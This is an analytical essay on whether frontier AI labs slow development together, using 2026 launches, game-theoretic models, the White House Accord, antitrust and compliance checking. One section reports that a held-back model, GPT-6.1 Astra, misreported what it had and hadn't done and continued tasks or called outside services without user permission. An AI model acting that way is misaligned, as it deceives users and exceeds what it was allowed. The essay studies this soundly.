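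Epoch AI's model database includes release dates, so researchers could measure the gaps between rivals' launches and compare them with the gaps expected by chance. They would have to separate new flagship models from cheaper versions of existing ones. Of the launches in the table, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were the most advanced. The September 22 models mainly offered lower prices. According to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than its predecessor, and OpenAI halved the price developers had been paying under a promotion for GPT-5.6.

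Those launches came days after the heads of both companies called for a slower pace at the frontier. The launches are compatible with those calls if a slowdown applies only to the most capable models. Anthropic also said Opus 5.5 had gone through the company's most rigorous alignment testing so far. But the launches would conflict with the calls if revenue from cheaper models paid for faster research on the next flagship.

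### Reports of shorter testing

OpenAI spent more than six months testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests for extreme dangers into a single week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

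In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities now had only days, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is plausible, since software can run tests in an afternoon that might take a team weeks. But automation helps less with unfamiliar dangers, because somebody first has to think of a test for them.

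Together, the reports are reasonable evidence that OpenAI's testing periods became shorter, but weaker evidence that rivals were the cause. OpenAI also gained experience, released models more often and made smaller changes between them, all of which could shorten testing even without competitors. Researchers could make a better comparison by looking at models that OpenAI had already scheduled when a rival made a surprise announcement, and checking whether testers then lost time.

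Since then, companies have been more willing to describe how rigorous their testing is than how long it takes. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged when it released Sonnet 5.5 that no set of evaluations can reliably catch every way a model might fail. A longer test period would help with some of the failures that evaluations miss, particularly those that appear only after days of use.

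### Models that labs held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布下一代新模型GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) reports that it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to carry on with a task or call outside services without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

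Competition doesn't always determine the date of a release. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to go ahead. It was about to hold its annual developer conference, where it had introduced new models before, and developers are among the customers it most wants to win from Anthropic.

Waiting may not have cost OpenAI much, however. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. Suppose Astra earned 100 a month and GPT-6.1 would have added 10. A month's delay would then cost OpenAI 10, plus whatever it lost to competitors, whereas a lab with no comparable model on the market would lose 110. GPT-6.1's faults also made it less attractive to customers, since businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work. OpenAI was also under political pressure after its agents had misbehaved during the summer, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The episode therefore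 can't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that was profitable, popular with customers and dangerous mainly to other people.

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 comes closer to that case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Misuse mostly harms people other than the customer, so the market gives Anthropic less reason to wait. The pause has no fixed end date, so rivals can't tell how long they will have the market for newer models to themselves. Anthropic can also decide for itself when the filters are good enough.

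### What release dates leave out

A company can use a model itself while general release is paused. According to 第一财经's *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026), when OpenAI previewed GPT-6 Astra on September 1, Altman said the company had finished training it some time before. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Astra therefore had at least three relevant dates (the end of training, the public launch and full access), and the public knew only the launch date precisely.

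Release dates can give a false picture of progress if the time between training and release changes. Suppose a lab finishes training a model every four months, in months 0, 4 and 8, but tests the first for one month, the second for two and the third for three. It releases them in months 1, 6 and 11. Outsiders see a new model every five months and conclude that the lab has slowed down, although its research is as fast as before. If testing instead shrinks from three months to two and then one, the releases come in months 3, 6 and 9, and the lab seems to be speeding up.

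Release dates can be misleading when used to compare labs' progress. If two labs finish equally good models on the same day, and one tests for two months and the other for six, the more careful lab looks four months behind. If its rival believes this, it may slow down, or it may rush to exploit a lead it doesn't have.

As AI does more of the work of AI research, a lab that keeps its best model private may fall behind in sales while moving ahead in research. 吕 (2026), in *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新*, describes competition in October 2026 as shifting from models towards products, agents and prices. Public launches would give that impression even if companies were still competing to build the most capable models but keeping them private.

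Labs could make the race easier to follow by publishing, for each model, when training ended, when staff began using it, how long safety testing lasted and when they had originally planned to release it. The planned date would be especially useful. GPT-5.2 would have looked like an ordinary December release if The Verge had not reported a planned date for it.

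## When rivals slow down together

If labs published the date they finished training each model, they could see whether their rivals were holding back. A lab that saw a rival holding back might do the same, or it might take the chance to get ahead. Its choice would depend on how much it would gain by racing alone and how much it would lose by holding back alone.

### Three games with different payoffs

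Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 100. If they develop at the same speed, each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. But racing can cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows each lab's expected earnings under three assumptions about the risk of disaster.

| Game | Chance of disaster if one races | Chance if both race | Both pace | Lab races alone | Lab paces alone | Both race |
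|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20% | 20% | 50 | 64 | 16 | 40 |
| Stag hunt | 50% | 50% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Chicken | 10% | 80% | 50 | 72 | 18 | 10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab earns more by racing, whatever its rival does (64 instead of 50 if the rival paces, and 40 instead of 16 if the rival races). Both labs therefore race and earn 40 each, although they would earn 50 each if both paced. Trust doesn't help, because a lab certain that its rival will pace still earns more by racing.

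The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. In this game, each lab prefers to pace if the other paces (a payoff of 50 against 40) and to race if the other races (25 against 10). A lab does best to pace if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same. If racing carried a 70% chance of disaster, a 26% likelihood that the rival will pace would be enough.

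Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each lab prefers to race if the other paces (a payoff of 72 against 50) but to pace if the other races (18 against 10). A lab that visibly commits to racing can therefore make its rival slow down, which gives both a reason to commit first. If neither can commit, they may choose at random, and in that equilibrium both race simultaneously about 54% of the time.

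The source of the danger helps determine which game the labs are playing. If the danger comes from the most advanced model in existence, a second lab joining the race adds no danger. In that case, these payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 37.5% and a stag hunt when it is higher. The game is chicken only if a second racer adds a lot of danger, for example because close rivals skip tests that a lab with a clear lead would run.

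A penalty for racing can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A fine of 20 would reduce the payoff from racing alone to 44, below the 50 from pacing together. Racing would still be the better reply to a rival that raced (20, against 16 for pacing), so each lab would need to trust the other to pace. A fine above 24 would make pacing the best choice whatever the rival did.

Trust is harder to achieve with more labs. Suppose a lab needs to be at least 60% sure that all its rivals will pace. A single rival that is 90% likely to pace meets that threshold, but six such rivals, deciding independently, would all pace only 53% of the time.

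### A race against a moving safety threshold

Labs can also change speed as they watch one another, and safety research can catch up with them. Fudenberg and Koh include both possibilities in their September 2026 model of when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, there is a risk of disaster, which may grow as the firm gets further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

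A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Each firm's profits grow at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace along the threshold.

Suppose the firms are level at the threshold, g is 0.5, α − β is 4% a year and the firms discount future profits at a rate r of 8% a year. Pacing lets profits grow at 2% a year without danger, so each firm's future is worth

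1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.08 − 0.02) = 16.7

times its current annual profit. Racing doubles the growth rate but exposes the firms to a hazard λ, which is constant in this example. Its value is

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.04 + λ).

| Hazard when racing, per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| 2% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 3% | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| 5% | 11.1 | 16.7 |

The two are equal at a hazard of 2% because racing then adds two percentage points of growth and two of danger.

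### Racing only, both, or pacing only

The hazard at which racing and pacing are worth the same, (1 − g)(α − β), is the lower of two boundaries in the model. The upper one is (1 − g)α. If α is 6% and β is 2%, the upper boundary is 3%, and there are three regions:

| Hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Race, but not pace together permanently |
| 2% to 3% | Either race or pace |
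| Above 3% | Pace, but not race in every situation |

The boundaries differ because a firm gains when its rival slows down. A firm that slows from full speed to half speed loses three points of profit growth, but it regains one if its rival slows too, for a net loss of two. At a hazard of 2.5%, slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the rival also slows, so this middle region works like a stag hunt. Above 3%, a firm that is ahead gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does.

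Below 2%, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, pacing can last whenever both firms prefer it to racing. Each sees immediately when the other speeds up and can do the same, so neither can build a lead.

The firms' preferences may still be bad for everyone else. A hazard of 1.9% a year adds up to a 17% chance of disaster over ten years, yet these firms would race, because they count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also counted some of the harm to society.

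Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.75, the boundaries fall to 1% and 1.5%, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. Those firms also develop faster, since the threshold moves faster.

Starting early matters too. If the firms are already above the threshold, the danger continues while they wait for safety to catch up, and their profits stop growing. By the paper's formulas, two evenly matched firms facing a hazard of 2.5% would wait up to about 23 months, but would keep racing if safety were further behind than that. With a hazard of 4%, they would wait up to almost six years.

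In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that holds back can lead its rival to hold back too. The firm's choice then affects the level of danger, and greater danger makes holding back more attractive. In the preemption model of AGI deployment, by contrast, a lab that is sure its rival will deploy faces the same danger whether or not it deploys, so the danger doesn't affect its decision.

The model has only two firms, and both know where the safety threshold is. Real labs disagree about where the threshold is. A lab that thinks safety research is a year further along than its rivals think it is could race past their threshold while believing that it was pacing.

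### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh treat the time between a firm using a model internally and releasing it as a lag during which a rival can't see the firm's progress. In their analysis, new capabilities produce profits and danger only at the end of the lag.

The lag before a rival finds out gives a firm time to cheat. If the rival is developing at half speed, a firm that secretly races at full speed for a year gains a lead of half a year's full-speed development. The rival may start racing once it finds out, but it can't close the gap because both firms are then moving at full speed.

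In the example, firms facing a hazard of 2.5% can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 11 years. If the hazard is 2.1%, just above the lower boundary, the limit is about 21 months. These limits are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If every rate were ten times as high, the limits would fall to about 13 months and two months. A lag of a few months could then prevent pacing.

Information has the opposite effect in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where publicly known capabilities can lead teams to take more risks. Those teams choose their precautions once, and each uses the information to work out how cautious it can be without falling too far behind. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting, so they can use information to respond to a rival that abandons the joint slowdown.

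Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a lab and follow its unreleased models. They give METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example. This supports pacing only if rivals learn what the evaluators find. An evaluator who reports only to the lab's management may make the lab safer, but gives competitors no reason to trust the lab.

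### The calls for a slower pace

Several groups had asked for coordination before the heads of the labs did. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Lab employees published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter the same month. OpenAI responded, as quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

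In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for labs to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. The essay proposed embedding evaluators at every company, having industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace, and coordinating with China while keeping export controls in place.

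Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call for a slowdown. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

A lab gives up nothing by calling for restraint, whether or not it intends to slow down, so a step that does require it to give something up is better evidence of its intentions.

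### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord set out four voluntary steps, including internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to review the auditors' reports. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

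Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, while supporting the rapid construction of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord could make each company safer, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord contains no penalties and does not address how fast labs develop AI.

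The audits might help indirectly if they revealed how capable the companies' unreleased models were. But under the accord, the auditors report to each company's own board, so competitors would learn little unless the companies published the reports.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's training delay and its experimental 14-day wait could both reduce its lead. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted better security and alignment before it trained the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

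Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two or three days later as a result. Both can be true, because Anthropic can use the methods it develops in the meantime once training starts.

A longer wait between developing a model and using it for research would delay automation more than the 14-day wait would. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a rule, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay the automation of white-collar work by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

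Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery unrelated to the delay.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the value of a leader's slowdown depends on what rivals do after they catch up. In one example, a leader slows down while its rival closes the gap. If the rival then slows down too, the leader's restraint leads to lasting safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its advantage for a short period of safety and earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

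No rival is known to have announced a matching delay in the first days after November 30. That is too short a time to conclude that none will, and a lab could postpone a training run without telling anyone. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but that was two months before Anthropic announced its delay, and OpenAI delayed a release rather than a training run. If Anthropic remains the only lab to delay training, it can still reduce the danger, but in Gan's model one lab acting alone achieves less than a third of what a common rule would.

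Anthropic may also influence its rivals through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Amodei writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone earns 14 more than pacing together, so a lab that lost 15 because racing drove away researchers would prefer to pace if its rival did.

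This is a company's own account of its influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead its competitors to overestimate how much the practice matters. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by staying near the front.

### Whether the leading labs are protecting their profits

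A slowdown could benefit the companies already ahead, which would keep their customers, spend less on the next model and face fewer new competitors. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a hostile blog post, describes Amodei's September plan as an attempt to restrict open-weight models and let the leading labs regulate themselves.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but argues that the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. Karpf notes that Amodei's concern was not great enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank regulators, but Karpf replies that bank regulators work because the government can impose serious penalties.

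Amodei's November essay partly answers that objection. It calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Those last two positions would be odd for a company that only wanted protection from regulation.

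A rule that benefits the leading labs can also benefit the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace because it is profitable. With a hazard of 3%, pacing makes each firm about 17% more valuable than racing would. Under some conditions, though, the two firms would earn even more by taking turns developing above the safety threshold while the other held back, so labs free to design their own agreement might choose one that left some of the danger in place.

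A rule's design is a better guide to which companies it will restrain than its supporters' motives are. A cap on the share of compute that the largest labs devote to capability research mainly restrains those labs, while requiring an expensive licence to release a model would mainly keep out smaller competitors.

### Whether foreign labs would follow

If American labs slow down, they might only let Chinese labs catch up. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic and its American rivals all paused for six weeks while Chinese labs kept going, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

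Amodei opposes a general pause for this reason, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". The November essay instead argues for a moderate slowdown, which the United States could make without falling behind because it can also hold China back, for example with export controls on chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Lifland considers this inadequate. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

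An agreement to slow down could be in both countries' interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear a catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little, especially when they are almost level. At intermediate levels of fear, they may face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

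A simplified version shows how bad a catastrophe has to be for both states to do better by pausing. Suppose the states are equal, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, for an expected value of 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to finish first, but with a 15% chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.85 minus 15% of the harm a catastrophe would do. Pausing together is better if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser would still get 0.3, the threshold falls to about 1.3. Sharing the benefits of AI could therefore make a pause easier to agree on.

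In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a follower that stops at the threshold can catch up without adding to the danger. Chinese labs could likewise narrow the gap for a while without making a pause by the leaders pointless, but the leaders would need some confidence about what those labs would do next.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to limit their output usually break the law, even if they have a good reason. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety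 work did not need to wait for one.

Labs may not need an agreement to slow down together. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never negotiate; each only watches the other and responds. Similar behaviour alone generally isn't enough for American courts to find collusion, because they require evidence of an agreement. But a lab's offer to slow down if its rivals do, which could establish trust in a stag hunt, could also be presented by a plaintiff as an invitation to form a cartel.

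A law that set the same limit for every lab would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with their competitors. Regulators could also say in advance which discussions they consider acceptable. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance.

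### Checking that labs comply

A lab could promise to slow down and secretly keep going. It could describe capability research as safety work, or use a new model for research during a waiting period. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who might notice either tactic, but a rival would still have to believe that the evaluators saw everything important.

Poor detection also makes penalties less effective. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lab gains 14 by racing while its rival paces. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, a fine has to exceed 56 to deter racing, which is more than the 50 the lab earns by pacing.

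Some limits are easier to check than others. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. This requires someone to judge how capable a model is and whether its protections are good enough. Lifland expects such judgements to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is immature, and prefers caps on the compute that labs use for AI research. Inspectors could measure a lab's compute use more objectively than they could measure danger, but they would still have to decide which of it counted as research.

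Pacing can break down because of mistakes as well as cheating. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs respond to any reported breach by racing forever. If evaluators had a 5% chance each quarter of wrongly reporting a breach, pacing would last only five years on average, even if every lab was honest. A milder response, such as speeding up only until the suspected cheat had lost its advantage, would let the labs recover from a false alarm. It would also punish cheating less, so it would work best where evaluators caught most breaches.
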